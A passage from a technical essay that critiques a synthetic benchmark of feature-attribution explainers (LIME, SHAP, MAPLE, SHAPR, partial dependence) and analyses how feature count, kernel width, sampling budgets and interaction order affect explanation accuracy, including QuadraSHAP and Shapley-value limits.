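| Non-linear operators per term | 0, 0.375, 0.75, 1.125, 1.5 |
| Interactions per active feature | 0, 0.167, 0.333, 0.5 |
| Interaction order | 2 or 3 |

For example, in a model with 16 features, no dummies, 0.375 non-linear operators per term and 0.333 interactions per active feature, six features go through a function such as a square or an exponential, the other ten enter unchanged, and about five pairs or triples interact. The highest non-linear setting has more operators than terms, so some features go through two functions in a row.

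The values in the table can be combined in 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 2,000 ways, which suggests one model for each combination. If so, there were 200 models of each size, and 500 models had no interactions, so the order setting had no effect on them.

The generator joins features mostly by multiplying them. In an interaction without non-linear operators, each join is a product with probability 0.8 and a quotient with probability 0.2. Non-linear interactions can also take the smaller or larger of two features, or apply a function to the whole term.

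### Data and settings

Carmichael and Scheirer drew each feature independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and discarded 16 models whose formulas produced non-real numbers. They used 500√d rows of data for a model with d features, or about 707 rows for two features and 16,000 for 1,024. The number of rows per feature therefore fell from about 354 in the smallest models to about 16 in the largest.

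The test used mostly default settings for the explainers, without tuning. LIME drew 5,000 altered inputs for each explanation, regardless of model size. That is 2,500 per coefficient with two features and fewer than five with 1,024. SHAP received 100 background points made by k-means clustering, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its average. MAPLE used a forest of 200 trees.

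The non-default settings favoured complete explanations over short ones. LIME could use all d features, and SHAP ran without the regularisation that would have removed many of them. These settings suit a test of accuracy, but a user who asks LIME for the ten most important features would get a different explanation.

### What the plots show

The main results are plots showing that the average cosine and Euclidean distances between the explanations and the true contributions increase with the number of features and the interaction order. Carmichael and Scheirer report that they also increase with the number of interactions. They give no table of distances for the synthetic models, so only the direction of each trend is known.

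SHAP came closest to the truth on both distances. Part of its lead comes from the scoring, which adds back the averages that SHAP subtracts but discards the intercepts of LIME and MAPLE. The rest is consistent with the group-sum result. Exact Shapley values would score perfectly on all of these models, so SHAP's only source of error was estimation.

LIME and MAPLE ranked in a different order under cosine distance than under Euclidean distance. If four effects each contribute 1, an explanation that assigns 2 to each has a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 2, while one that gets two effects right and omits the others has distances of 0.29 and 1.41. An explainer with the right proportions but the wrong scale can therefore do better on cosine distance and worse on Euclidean distance than a more selective one. The averages for LIME and MAPLE also cover different models, because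 LIME failed on many that MAPLE could explain.

Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR handled interactions much worse than SHAP. When features are independent, both methods estimate the same values, so the interactions themselves cannot be the reason. Chance correlations in the data look too weak to have much effect, because with 16 features and 2,000 rows, the other 15 features would explain less than 1% of any one feature's variance. A more likely cause is the version of SHAPR that gives more weight to rows resembling the input, which makes its estimates noisier because it averages over fewer effective rows. The published list of settings does not include SHAPR, so it is unclear whether they tested that version.

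### The missing explanations

None of the five explainers managed to explain every model.

| Explainer | Models explained | Main cause of failure | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 82% | Invalid altered inputs | 6 days |
| LIME | 39% | Invalid altered inputs | About 6 hours |
| MAPLE | 80% | Time or memory | Over the 2-week limit |
| SHAP | 91% | Invalid altered inputs | About 18 hours |
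| SHAPR | 40% | Time or memory | Over the 2-week limit |

Each job had 16 processor cores and about 10 gigabytes of memory, with up to 128 gigabytes available when jobs shared memory. LIME's total running time was much lower than SHAP's, partly because LIME finished fewer than half as many models. LIME averaged about 28 seconds per model explained, and SHAP about 36. MAPLE was faster than SHAP on models with up to 64 features and slower on larger ones.

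MAPLE and SHAPR may have failed only on models above a certain size. There were 200 models of each size, so SHAPR would explain 40% of them all if it succeeded on every model with up to 16 features and none with more. MAPLE would reach its 80% with a limit of 256 features. This is a guess, because Carmichael and Scheirer don't break the failures down by size, but it agrees with their account of explainers running out of time and memory. If it is right, the trend for SHAPR covers only four of the ten sizes.

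LIME failed for a different reason. Its standard software draws altered values from a normal distribution with the feature's mean and standard deviation. A feature inside a logarithm has to be positive, so its data run from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. About 4% of the normal draws are negative, so for roughly 200 of 5,000 altered inputs, the model would have to take the logarithm of a negative number, and the regression can't use the result.

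A single square root or logarithm is enough to stop LIME, and large models nearly always have one. About 27% of the non-linear single-input functions that the generator draws are square roots or logarithms. A model with three such functions therefore has a 39% chance of containing neither, and a model with 19 has a chance of about 0.3%. Averaging these chances over the whole grid, and ignoring functions inside interactions, predicts that LIME would finish on just under 40% of the models. It actually finished on 39%.

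This explains why LIME seems to improve in the plots as features are added. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that it succeeded only on the simpler of the large models. Even with 95% dummies, a model with 1,024 features has about 51 active ones, and at the lowest non-zero setting for non-linearity, 19 of those go through a non-linear function. Almost every model of that size that LIME could explain must therefore have had only plain features and interactions, with no non-linear functions. At two or four features, the models LIME could explain include many curved main effects, which a straight line fits badly.

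The missing models also affect comparisons between explainers, because each explainer's average covers only the models it finished. SHAP's lead probably holds, since SHAP explained the largest share of the models, including many that the others failed to explain. The comparison between LIME and MAPLE is much less reliable, and it would be fairer if it used only the models that both explained.

Whether these failures count against an explainer depends on how it is used. Carmichael and Scheirer treat any failure on a valid input as a limitation of the method or its software. That is reasonable for LIME, since real models may also reject a negative income or age. But many models, including ordinary neural networks, return a number for any numerical input, so LIME would not fail on them for this reason.

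### Factors that change together

Other things changed along the horizontal axis besides the number of features. With the other settings fixed, a model with twice as many features also has about twice as many main effects, interactions and dummies. It has fewer data rows per feature, and LIME has fewer samples per coefficient. A plot that averages over all the other settings doesn't show which of these changes made the explanations worse.

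Some of the rise in Euclidean distance is automatic. If the number of effect groups grows in proportion to d and the error in each group stays the same, the distance grows by a factor of √512, or about 23, between the smallest and largest models. Cosine distance does not grow automatically in this way, because the vector of true contributions lengthens along with the errors. The rise in cosine distance with d is therefore better evidence that explanations get worse relative to the contributions they describe.

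The effect of the number of interactions is very hard to separate from the effect of the number of features. The generator allows at most one interaction for every two active features, so a model with 127 features can have no more than 63. Any model with more than 63 interactions has at least 256 features. Isolating the effect of interactions would require comparing models with the same number of features or fitting a regression that includes all five settings.

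Interactions also change how finely the test can compare contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer limited the number of interactions because, with too many, MatchEffects may be unable to separate the contributions. The limit keeps most groups small when features interact in pairs, but not when they interact in triples. With half as many random triples as active features, each feature belongs to 1.5 triples on average, and chains of shared features connect most of the model. About 76% of the active features then fall into a single group and about 22% are on their own, according to a standard calculation for large random networks.

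Merging groups can raise or lower the measured error. If ten features are each overstated by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.32 when the test compares them separately and 1 when it compares their total. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, which is closer to SHAP's situation.

Interaction order is easier to separate from model size, since the grid includes pairs and triples at nearly every size. Models with two features can't contain a triple, and the smallest models often have no interactions because their allotted number rounds down to zero. The plot has only three points for interaction order, and the first, labelled order one, consists of models without interactions. The step from one to two therefore shows what happens when interactions are added, and only the step from two to three shows what happens when their order rises.

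### Quotients and very large outputs

The way the generator joins features can also affect the size of the errors. Products of features between −1 and 1 typically get smaller as they gain factors. Their root-mean-square size is 0.33 for a pair and 0.19 for a triple, so an explainer that missed these interactions completely would make a smaller error on each triple than on each pair. If all interactions were plain products, a higher order could therefore make the absolute errors smaller.

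Quotients, by contrast, can become very large. The term x₄/x₁ is 1 when both features are 0.5, but 50 when x₁ falls to 0.01. With the weights above, the chance of at least one quotient is 20% for a pair, which has one join, and 36% for a triple, which has two. Among ten pairs, it is 89%. Models with higher-order or more numerous interactions are therefore more likely to produce extreme outputs, and some of the disagreement that appears in the plots as an effect of interactions may come from division by numbers close to zero.

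Extreme outputs can make every explainer in the test less accurate. A few enormous values can distort the regressions that LIME and MAPLE fit, and the averages that partial dependence and SHAP compute. For example, if x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of 1/x₁ is infinite, so the average computed from any finite sample depends heavily on its few smallest values of x₁.

Condensing SHAP's background data with k-means would widen any mismatch between the average that SHAP subtracts and the one that the test adds back. Suppose a cluster contains two rows with x₄ = 0.5, one with x₁ = 0.01 and the other with x₁ = 0.19. The quotients are 50 and 2.6, which average 26.3. K-means replaces the two rows with a single point at x₁ = 0.1, where the quotient is 5.

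The main effect 1/x₁ would cause both problems without any interaction. However, only two of the generator's one-input functions, the cotangent and the cosecant, grow without limit near zero as 1/x₁ does, and the generator rarely draws either. Rerunning the test with products in place of quotients would show how much of the trend remains.

### An example that doesn't fit

Carmichael and Scheirer illustrate SHAP's errors with the expression

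x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

The average cosine distance was 0.492 and the average Euclidean distance was 2.54. The gap widened as one of the features approached zero.

x₁ and x₄ form a single effect group, so the gap should have been the same for every input. Sampling can't be the cause either, because the model's four features have only 16 coalitions, which can all be evaluated.

The mismatch in averages just described could produce a large constant error, because the expression contains a quotient. A constant error of 2.54 would reproduce the reported Euclidean distance but not the reported cosine distance. If both features are uniform between 0 and 1, the expression is negative for about 20% of inputs. Adding 2.54 everywhere would give the wrong sign for about 16% of inputs and a cosine distance of about 0.32. Subtracting 2.54 would give the wrong sign for about 36% and a cosine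 distance of about 0.71. The reported cosine distance lies between the two.

So the published averages agree with the description of a gap that varies from one input to another. The cause of the gap could be in the software, in the handling of inputs near zero or in the plotted comparison. Carmichael and Scheirer don't explain it, but they released the generated models, the data and both sets of contributions, so someone should be able to find the cause. Until then, the example is weak evidence that interactions cause SHAP's errors.

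### How to read "begin to fail"

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the explainers "begin to fail" as models have more features, more interactions and higher-order interactions. The experiment shows that average distances rise, but it doesn't define how large a distance counts as failure. It therefore gives no threshold, such as 50 features or third-order interactions, beyond which an explainer can no longer be trusted. An average can also rise because a few explanations become very inaccurate while most stay accurate.

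The results also do not extend beyond third-order interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that if explainers do poorly on these models, we should not expect them to do well on typical neural networks, which have more interactions of higher order. This would follow if difficulty depended only on the number and order of interactions. But many of the synthetic models contain logarithms, square roots and quotients that are undefined for some inputs or grow without limit near others. A neural network built from ordinary layers has neither problem, so it may be easier to explain in that respect.

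They blame the errors on the explainers' assumptions, chiefly that features are independent and that models are close to linear over small regions. The first assumption can't explain the errors on the synthetic models, because the features there were independent. The second applies to LIME and MAPLE but not to SHAP, whose Shapley values don't rely on local linearity. The remaining possible causes of SHAP's errors are the sampling of coalitions and the condensed background data.

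Better settings might have changed the results. LIME used 5,000 samples regardless of the number of features, which is plenty for ten features but few for a thousand. SHAP's 100 background points also had to represent more features as the models grew. Carmichael and Scheirer defend not tuning the explainers by arguing that a user would need to know the model's inner workings to choose the most faithful settings. That applies to LIME's neighbourhood width, since no width is right for every purpose. It is less convincing for sample sizes, because more samples generally bring an explainer closer to the values it is designed to estimate, and a user can check whether the explanation has stopped changing.

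As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with larger sampling budgets or extended it to interactions of order four and above. Carmichael and Scheirer proposed testing explainers that report interactions directly, which MatchEffects can already handle. A simpler first step would be to rerun SHAP on the same 2,000 models with more coalitions and the full background data. If SHAP's errors nearly disappeared, they came from estimation. Otherwise, the software or the scoring would need checking.

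## The number of features

Suppose a loan model uses 10 features, and the bank adds 20 columns that the model ignores. The total number of features, d, rises from 10 to 30, and the number of coalitions, 2ᵈ, rises from 1,024 to more than a billion, but the number of active features stays at 10. Whether an accurate explanation then needs more queries depends on the explainer.

All of these increases happened together in Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic models, so their plots can't show which one made explanations worse. The arithmetic of each explainer can show this, and the answer differs between Kernel SHAP and LIME.

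### Additive models under Kernel SHAP

Take a model with no interactions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), and let mⱼ be the average of fⱼ over the background data. A feature in coalition S adds fⱼ(xⱼ), and an absent feature adds mⱼ. Hence

v(S) = Σ mⱼ + Σ [fⱼ(xⱼ) − mⱼ]

where the first sum covers all the features and the second covers those in S. Kernel SHAP's regression has the same form, with the first sum as φ₀ and each bracket as φⱼ. These values fit every coalition perfectly, so they minimise the squared error for any sample of coalitions and any weights. They are the only solution once the sample has full rank, which means that it supplies as many independent equations as there are unknowns.

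Kernel SHAP fixes φ₀ and the sum of the feature attributions in advance, which leaves d − 1 unknowns for d features. With three features, the coalition {1} gives φ₁, the coalition {2} gives φ₂, and subtracting both from the sum gives φ₃. Two of the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones are therefore enough. The pair {1} and {2,3} would not be enough, because {2,3} gives the sum minus φ₁, which repeats the first equation. For 1,024 features, 1,023 suitable coalitions are enough, out of about 10³⁰⁸.

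An R version of Kernel SHAP is consistent with this result. According to RDocumentation, it gives the same answer for additive models as a function that computes the additive contributions directly, as long as the full training data are used as the background.

A large number of features, d, does not cause sampling error by itself, even though there are 2ᵈ coalitions. The number of queries needed for an additive model grows in proportion to d. The choice of coalitions affects the estimated contributions only if the model has interactions, because then no set of contributions fits all the coalitions.

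### The default query budget

By default, Kernel SHAP uses 2d + 2,048 samples per explanation, according to the SHAP software's documentation. This budget compares as follows with the number of coalitions, excluding the empty and full coalitions, whose values Kernel SHAP always uses.

| d | Coalitions | Default budget | Share covered | Budget per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 126 | 2,062 | All | – |
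| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | All | – |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% | 173 |
| 16 | 65,534 | 2,080 | 3% | 130 |
| 127 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 2,302 | Practically none | 18 |
| 1,024 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 4,096 | Practically none | 4 |

The sampling budget covers every coalition for models with up to 11 features. Carmichael and Scheirer's models had 2, 4, 7, 16 or more features, so with this budget, SHAP's errors on the models with 2, 4 or 7 features can't come from sampling coalitions. At 1,024 features, the budget provides four coalitions per coefficient, which is plenty if the model is additive but leaves little data to average out anything the additive form can't fit.

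SHAP's documentation describes the budget as the number of times the model is re-evaluated. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for another implementation, gives the same default but describes the budget as the number of feature subsets. The two counts differ because Kernel SHAP fills in each subset from every row of background data. With 100 background rows, 2,080 subsets require 208,000 model outputs.

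The R package *kernelshap* computes exact SHAP values for up to eight features by default. With more features, it combines exact calculations with repeated sampling of coalitions in pairs, and it stops when the standard errors are small enough. The number of queries therefore depends on how hard the model is to explain as well as on the number of features.

A separate default setting in SHAP can prevent exact recovery even with enough coalitions. Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP has kept only ten features unless the user changes the setting. Suppose 20 features each contribute 0.1 to an additive model's prediction. The attributions must still sum to 2.0, so the ten features that are kept get 0.2 each on average, twice the correct amount, and the other ten get zero.

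Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to select features when the sample covered less than 20% of the coalitions, which happened with 14 or more features under the default budget. Carmichael and Scheirer turned this selection off, so it does not explain their results, but repeating their test with the current defaults would give much worse explanations for models with many active features.

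### Background data with many features

SHAP's documentation suggests using k-means to summarise the background data for larger problems. This summary can make SHAP less accurate as the number of features rises, even for additive models, because rows with many features are much harder to group tightly.

The main effect x², for example, has an average of 1/3 when x is uniform between −1 and 1. With two features, 100 clusters form roughly a 10 × 10 grid, so each cluster covers a range of about 0.2 in each feature. The average of x² over the cluster centres is about 0.330, very close to the correct value.

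With 1,024 features, each of the 100 clusters must contain values from the whole range of nearly every feature, so its centre is close to 0 in those features. The average of x² over the centres is also close to 0, so SHAP gives x² a contribution about 0.33 larger than it would with the full background data. Evaluating more coalitions would not reduce this error.

This error affects active features with curved main effects. Dummy features still get zero, and linear terms keep the correct average as long as the clusters are weighted by size. A random sample of 100 rows would avoid the problem, because its average of x² would have a standard error of about 0.03 for any d.

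If Carmichael and Scheirer's test adds back averages computed from the uncondensed rows, SHAP's measured error would rise with the number of features even in models without interactions. If it adds back averages from the condensed points, the two errors cancel. Running SHAP on their additive models with random background rows would show how much of the trend comes from condensing the rows.

### LIME's default width

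LIME's kernel width, ν, sets how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance from the input. The documentation for the LIME software gives the default width for tabular data as 0.75√d, but other descriptions disagree:

- Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give √(0.75d), which is about 15% larger.
- Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, give 0.75d.
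- Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give 0.75, with no dependence on d.
- SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* gives √d for the R version, although the R code also multiplies this by 0.75.

All of these are between 0.75 and 1 for one feature, but they range from 0.75 to 75 for 100 features. The calculations below use the documented 0.75√d.

By default, LIME also divides each numerical feature into four bins at its quartiles. It picks a bin at random for each feature of an altered copy and draws a value from that bin. The regression then uses only whether each feature is in the same bin as the original input. If m features are in different bins, the copy's weight is

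exp(−m / 2ν²) = exp(−m / 1.125d)

Each feature has a 3/4 chance of landing in a different bin, so m, the number of features that do, averages 0.75d, with a standard deviation of about 0.43√d. The average grows faster than the spread, so with many features nearly all copies are at about the same relative distance from the input. With 100 features, m is typically between 71 and 79, and the weights are between 0.53 and 0.49. With 1,024 features, the weights typically vary by only about 1%. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change a regression, so LIME effectively fits an unweighted model to copies from the whole range of the data.

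In a model with d features, moving one feature out of the input's bin multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−1/(1.125d)). This factor is 0.41 for one feature, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. With a hundred features, LIME therefore gives almost as much weight to values in distant bins as to values in the input's own bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME computes when the width is very large. As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches

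βⱼ = [p / (p − 1)] × (E[f | feature j is in the input's bin] − E[f])

where p is the number of bins. This equals the model's average output when feature j is in the input's bin minus its average output when it is in any other bin. Both averages run over the full range of the other features. LIME has then become a coarse form of partial dependence.

Garreau and von Luxburg regard the default width as satisfactory because large widths avoid the unstable results they found at small ones. That is a good reason to prefer the default if the aim is stability, but an explanation fitted with a wide kernel does not describe how the model behaves near one input.

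### Adding dummy features to the example

Carmichael and Scheirer converted LIME's slopes into contributions, which requires the version without bins. This version draws each feature from a normal distribution, and the weights move the centre of the sample from the data mean towards the input. Garreau and von Luxburg give a formula for the centre. When the features are z-scores, the centre lies a fraction

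1 / (1 + ν²) = 1 / (1 + 0.5625d)

of the way from the mean to the input.

The model f = x₁ + x₂x₃ from earlier shows the effect at the input (0.5, 0.8, −0.5). The slope for x₂ equals the sample's centre for x₃, and vice versa, so x₂ and x₃ each get −0.4 times this fraction, while their true joint contribution is −0.4. With unlimited samples, and if every added feature is a dummy, LIME gives the following results.

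| d | Fraction of the way to the input | Contribution of x₂ and of x₃ | Sum for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | −0.149 | −0.298 |
| 10 | 0.15 | −0.060 | −0.121 |
| 16 | 0.10 | −0.040 | −0.080 |
| 100 | 0.017 | −0.007 | −0.014 |
| 1,024 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

LIME's account of the interaction almost disappears, although the model has not changed. More samples would only bring the results closer to the values in the table. Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the dummy features a coefficient of zero, as Garreau and von Luxburg proved for the version with bins. But the dummies still change the contributions of the active features, because LIME sets the kernel width from the number of columns.

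LIME's estimates of curved main effects shrink towards zero in the same way. For x² at x = 0.8, the tangent has a slope of 1.6. LIME's slope is 1.6 times the fraction in the table, or 0.03 with 100 features.

By 16 features, LIME has already lost 80% of the pair's joint contribution, so the kernel width can explain little of any further rise in error between 16 and 1,024 features. Some of the rise in LIME's error over the larger sizes in Carmichael and Scheirer's plots must therefore have another cause, such as Euclidean distance automatically growing with the number of effect groups.

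A user can avoid this effect by setting the width by hand or by choosing an option that centres the samples on the input. Centring the samples removes the dependence on d but not the error, because LIME then gives x₂ and x₃ the same contributions as the tangent and so counts the interaction twice.

### What a small width does

Keeping the width small as d grows does not work because too few of LIME's copies fall near the input. With four bins per feature, the chance that a copy matches the input's bin in all ten features is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million, so LIME's 5,000 copies are unlikely to include even one match.

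Even if some copies matched, they would be useless for the regression, because every feature in them would be in the same bin as in the input. The regression would have no values outside those bins to compare with. Garreau and von Luxburg show that all the coefficients approach zero as the width approaches zero.

The version without bins has a similar problem. Gaudel and colleagues used it to explain a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero, because nearly all the weight was on the input itself. LIME's regression penalises large coefficients, so it fits a constant when one point has nearly all the weight. When they raised the width from 0.75 to 100, the ranking of the features changed.

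A fixed width of 0.75 would fail with even a moderate number of features. If the kernel has the form that Garreau and von Luxburg use, the average weight of a copy is 0.6ᵈ when the input is at the data mean, and lower elsewhere. At the mean, 5,000 copies would have a total weight of about 30 with ten features, but only about 0.18 with 20 features, which is less than the original input's weight of 1. Increasing the width with √d keeps the copies from becoming irrelevant, but it makes the explanation less local.

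At widths between the extremes, the results can be erratic. For a kernel model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that a coefficient could change sign as the width changed. In their earlier analysis, which measured distances between the actual values rather than the bins, some widths could give an important feature a coefficient of zero. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight dummy features, a width of 1 gave the active features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, but a width of 0.53 reduced the second to zero. Under the default weights, the width does not affect the coefficients for linear models.

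Gaudel and colleagues propose a different solution, S-LIME, which weights the copies equally and draws them from a distribution that narrows around the input. As the distribution narrows, the coefficients approach the slopes of the tangent. This makes a small width usable, but only for models with useful slopes. A random forest's output is flat between its thresholds, so S-LIME assigns zero to every feature when the distribution is very narrow.

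### How many samples LIME needs

Garreau and von Luxburg also calculate how many samples are enough to guarantee accurate coefficients. This number grows at least as fast as d⁷, where d is the number of features. For ten features, four bins and a model with outputs between −1 and 1, it takes more than 10²⁰ samples to be 95% sure that the overall error is below 0.1. LIME needs far fewer in practice. In their experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, the averages over 100 runs matched the theory with 5,000 samples per run.

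An ordinary regression formula gives a more realistic estimate and separates the effects of active and dummy features. Suppose the model is the sum of a active features, each roughly uniform between −1 and 1. Each has a variance of 0.33, but the bins capture only part of it, because LIME's regression can't distinguish values within a bin or tell the other three bins apart. On average, about 0.23 of the variance per active feature is left over. This becomes noise in every coefficient, with a standard error of about

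√[1.2a / (5,000 − d)]

With ten active features and no dummy features, the standard error is 0.05. Adding 990 dummy features raises it only to 0.055, but if all 1,000 features are active, it rises to 0.55. The true coefficients are about 1 in size for inputs in the outer bins and 0.33 for those in the inner bins. With a standard error of 0.55, many of the estimates would be too noisy to interpret.

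Adding dummy features widens LIME's kernel and changes what LIME estimates, while adding active features makes the estimate noisier. More samples reduce the noise but do not restore the lost locality. When the model being explained is linear, the version of LIME without bins leaves no variation unexplained and recovers the model's slopes almost exactly, even with 1,000 active features.

### A benchmark study from 2026

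Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explainers using XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues' library of synthetic tests. Accuracy fell as the number of features rose, most of all for LIME. They also found that feature correlation affected accuracy more than the choice of explainer did, and that reliable comparisons required repeating the tests with several random seeds.

We would expect LIME's larger decline from its default width. But the conference programme has only an abstract, which gives no scores, range of feature counts or LIME settings. LIME could also have done worse because of sampling noise, or because some XAI-Bench tests compare explanations with Shapley values, which LIME does not try to estimate. The study modestly supports the general trend but does not identify its cause.

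Alkhonini and Fkih also report that exact methods become infeasible beyond ten features. Aas and colleagues gave a similar limit, but the limit depends on the model's speed and on how the method fills in absent features. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one explanation requires about 105 million model outputs. A model that produces a million outputs per second would need less than two minutes. With 30 features, it would need about 30 hours.

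### Using the structure of the model

The limit on exact calculation applies to methods that evaluate every coalition. If the model's formula is known, it may be possible to sum over the coalitions without evaluating each one. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that are sums of products, in which each factor depends on one feature.

For one such product, let uⱼ be the factor when feature j is present and aⱼ the factor when it is absent. The Shapley value of feature i is

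φᵢ = (uᵢ − aᵢ) ∫₀¹ Π [t uⱼ + (1 − t) aⱼ] dt

where the product covers all the other features. The formula comes from a different way of choosing coalitions. Pick a number t at random between 0 and 1, then let each of the other features join with probability t. Averaging over t produces exactly the weights in Shapley's formula. Since the features join independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so there is no need to list the coalitions.

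For the product x₂x₃ in the example, the present factors are 0.8 and −0.5, and the absent factors are each factor's average, 0. The integral for x₂ is the average of −0.5t, which is −0.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives −0.2, the same Shapley value as before.

With d features, the expression inside the integral is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, computes the integral exactly from the polynomial's values at d/2 points, rounded up. For 1,000 features, that is 500 points instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions. QuadraSHAP can use fewer points if the user accepts a small error, and it calculates in advance how many will guarantee that no feature's error exceeds the chosen limit.

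Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on four types of model with up to 1,000 features, of which 30% were informative. The limit on the error was one millionth. At 1,000 features, the median number of points required was:

- 4 for kernel ridge regression, which compares the input with each training example;
- 24 for Poisson regression, which predicts counts;
- 30 for naive Bayes;
- 43 for logistic regression.

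The number rose with d for Poisson regression, naive Bayes and logistic regression, but for kernel ridge regression it stayed at four or five as the number of features went from 50 to 1,000. QuadraSHAP computed one explanation for a kernel model with 1,000 features in 0.055 seconds on an ordinary processor, while an earlier exact method took 79 seconds. With 5,000 features, QuadraSHAP took 0.3 seconds.

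Their largest example was a Cox model, a standard model of survival times, with 396,065 measurements of DNA methylation from patients with brain tumours. Its output is the exponential of a weighted sum, which is a product of 396,065 factors and therefore an interaction among all the features with non-zero weights. The exact calculation took about five minutes per patient on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds, and the two results always differed by less than a fifth of that limit.

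So even a vast number of coalitions and an interaction of extremely high order need not cause estimation error when the calculation can use the model's structure. But the guarantee covers only the integral. The method does not correct any error from using only 30 background patients in the Cox explanations, and the guarantee does not cover rounding errors.

The method covers regression models with a logarithmic link, Cox models, naive Bayes, logistic regression, kernel models with product kernels, and decision trees and tree ensembles. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, it explains the odds rather than the probability. Exact Shapley values for the probability are believed to be intractable in general, even when the features are independent. The log-odds are additive, so explaining them requires no special method.

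QuadraSHAP also requires the model's factors, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP require only its outputs. An ordinary neural network is not written as a sum of a manageable number of such products, so Kernel SHAP still has to estimate the network's Shapley values from a sample of coalitions when there are more than a few dozen features.

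## Interaction order and explanations with one number per feature

With a method such as QuadraSHAP, a user can compute exact Shapley values even for an interaction among hundreds of thousands of features. However, the explanation still has only one number per feature, and the more features an interaction involves, the less a user can learn about it from those numbers. Even a simple product of features shows how much information they omit.

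### A product of k features

Suppose a model multiplies k independent features, each with an average of zero:

f(x) = x₁x₂…x_k

A coalition that lacks even one of these features has a value of zero, because the missing feature's factor averages zero. A feature therefore adds nothing unless it joins last, when it adds the whole product. Each feature is last in 1/k of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k of the product.

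Centred partial dependence gives every feature zero whenever k is at least two, because the other factors average zero.

The tangent counts the product k times. Its slope for each feature is the product of the other factors, and multiplying that slope by the feature's value gives the whole product again. This is a case of Euler's theorem, which applies to any smooth function whose output grows by a factor of tᵏ when all its inputs grow by a factor of t. For such a function,

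Σ xⱼ (∂f/∂xⱼ) = k f(x)

The tangent then needs a constant of −(k − 1) f(x) to match the prediction. The table uses the first k of the values 0.8, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.6.

| k | Product | Each Shapley value | Each partial dependence | Each tangent contribution | Tangent sum | Tangent constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.067 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
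| 4 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 | −0.36 |

LIME's result depends on where its weighted sample is centred. If the centre lies a fraction c of the way from the data mean to the input, LIME gives each feature in a k-way product cᵏ⁻¹ times the product, so the contributions sum to k cᵏ⁻¹ times the product. At LIME's default width, c is 0.15 for a model with ten features, and the contributions sum to 30% of a two-way product, 7% of a three-way product and 1.4% of a four-way product. A narrower kernel would help, but no single width gives the correct sum for every order. At c = 0.5, the contributions sum to all of a two-way product, 75% of a three-way product and half of a four-way product.

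Features with an average of zero are the extreme case, because their product contains only interactions. If the features run from 0 to 2 instead, raising one of them usually raises the product, so the product also contains main effects. These account for 86% of the variance of a two-way product, 73% for a three-way product and 62% for a four-way product. One number per feature can describe the main effects accurately, but their share of the variance shrinks as the interaction order rises.

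### What equal shares leave out

In the four-way product above, replacing any one feature with its average changes the output from 0.12 to 0. The feature's Shapley value is only 0.03, so a reader who took it for the effect of this replacement would expect the output to fall only to 0.09. For a product of k features, the reader would underestimate the effect by a fraction (k − 1)/k, which is half for a pair and 90% for a ten-way interaction.

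Two quite different models can also have the same Shapley values. Take the two features with values 0.8 and −0.5, and call them x₁ and x₂. The models

f = x₁x₂ and g = −0.25x₁ + 0.4x₂

both predict −0.4, and both features have a Shapley value of −0.2 in each model. If x₂ changes from −0.5 to 0.5, however, f rises to 0.4 and g only to 0. Nothing in the two explanations would warn a user of this difference.

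A Shapley value of zero does not mean that a feature is irrelevant either. In the model x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, with x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = −0.5, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0.75, the two terms are −0.4 and 0.6. The Shapley value of x₁ is half the first term plus a third of the second, or −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. But replacing x₁ with its average would change the prediction from 0.2 to 0.

Comparing explanations for many inputs can reveal an interaction that is not visible in a single explanation. In the additive model g, every input with x₁ = 0.8 has the same Shapley value for x₁. In f, the Shapley value for x₁ at these inputs is 0.4x₂, so it ranges from −0.4 to 0.4 if x₂ runs from −1 to 1. A plot of Shapley values against x₁ would show a line for g and a wide scatter for f.

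### When an explanation recovers the model

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) gives the exact condition under which this loss disappears. An explanation of order n gives a number to every group of up to n features. Ordinary Shapley values have order 1, and an explanation of order 2 also includes pairs. The paper proves that an explanation of order n recovers any model that is a sum of terms with at most n features each.

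The proof starts by working out what a group of features adds beyond its smaller subgroups. For a pair, this is

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty coalition. For a larger group S, one adds up the values of all its subsets, with a minus sign for each subset that lacks an odd number of the features in S. The result is the pure contribution of S. The pure contributions of all the groups, including the baseline v(∅), sum to the prediction.

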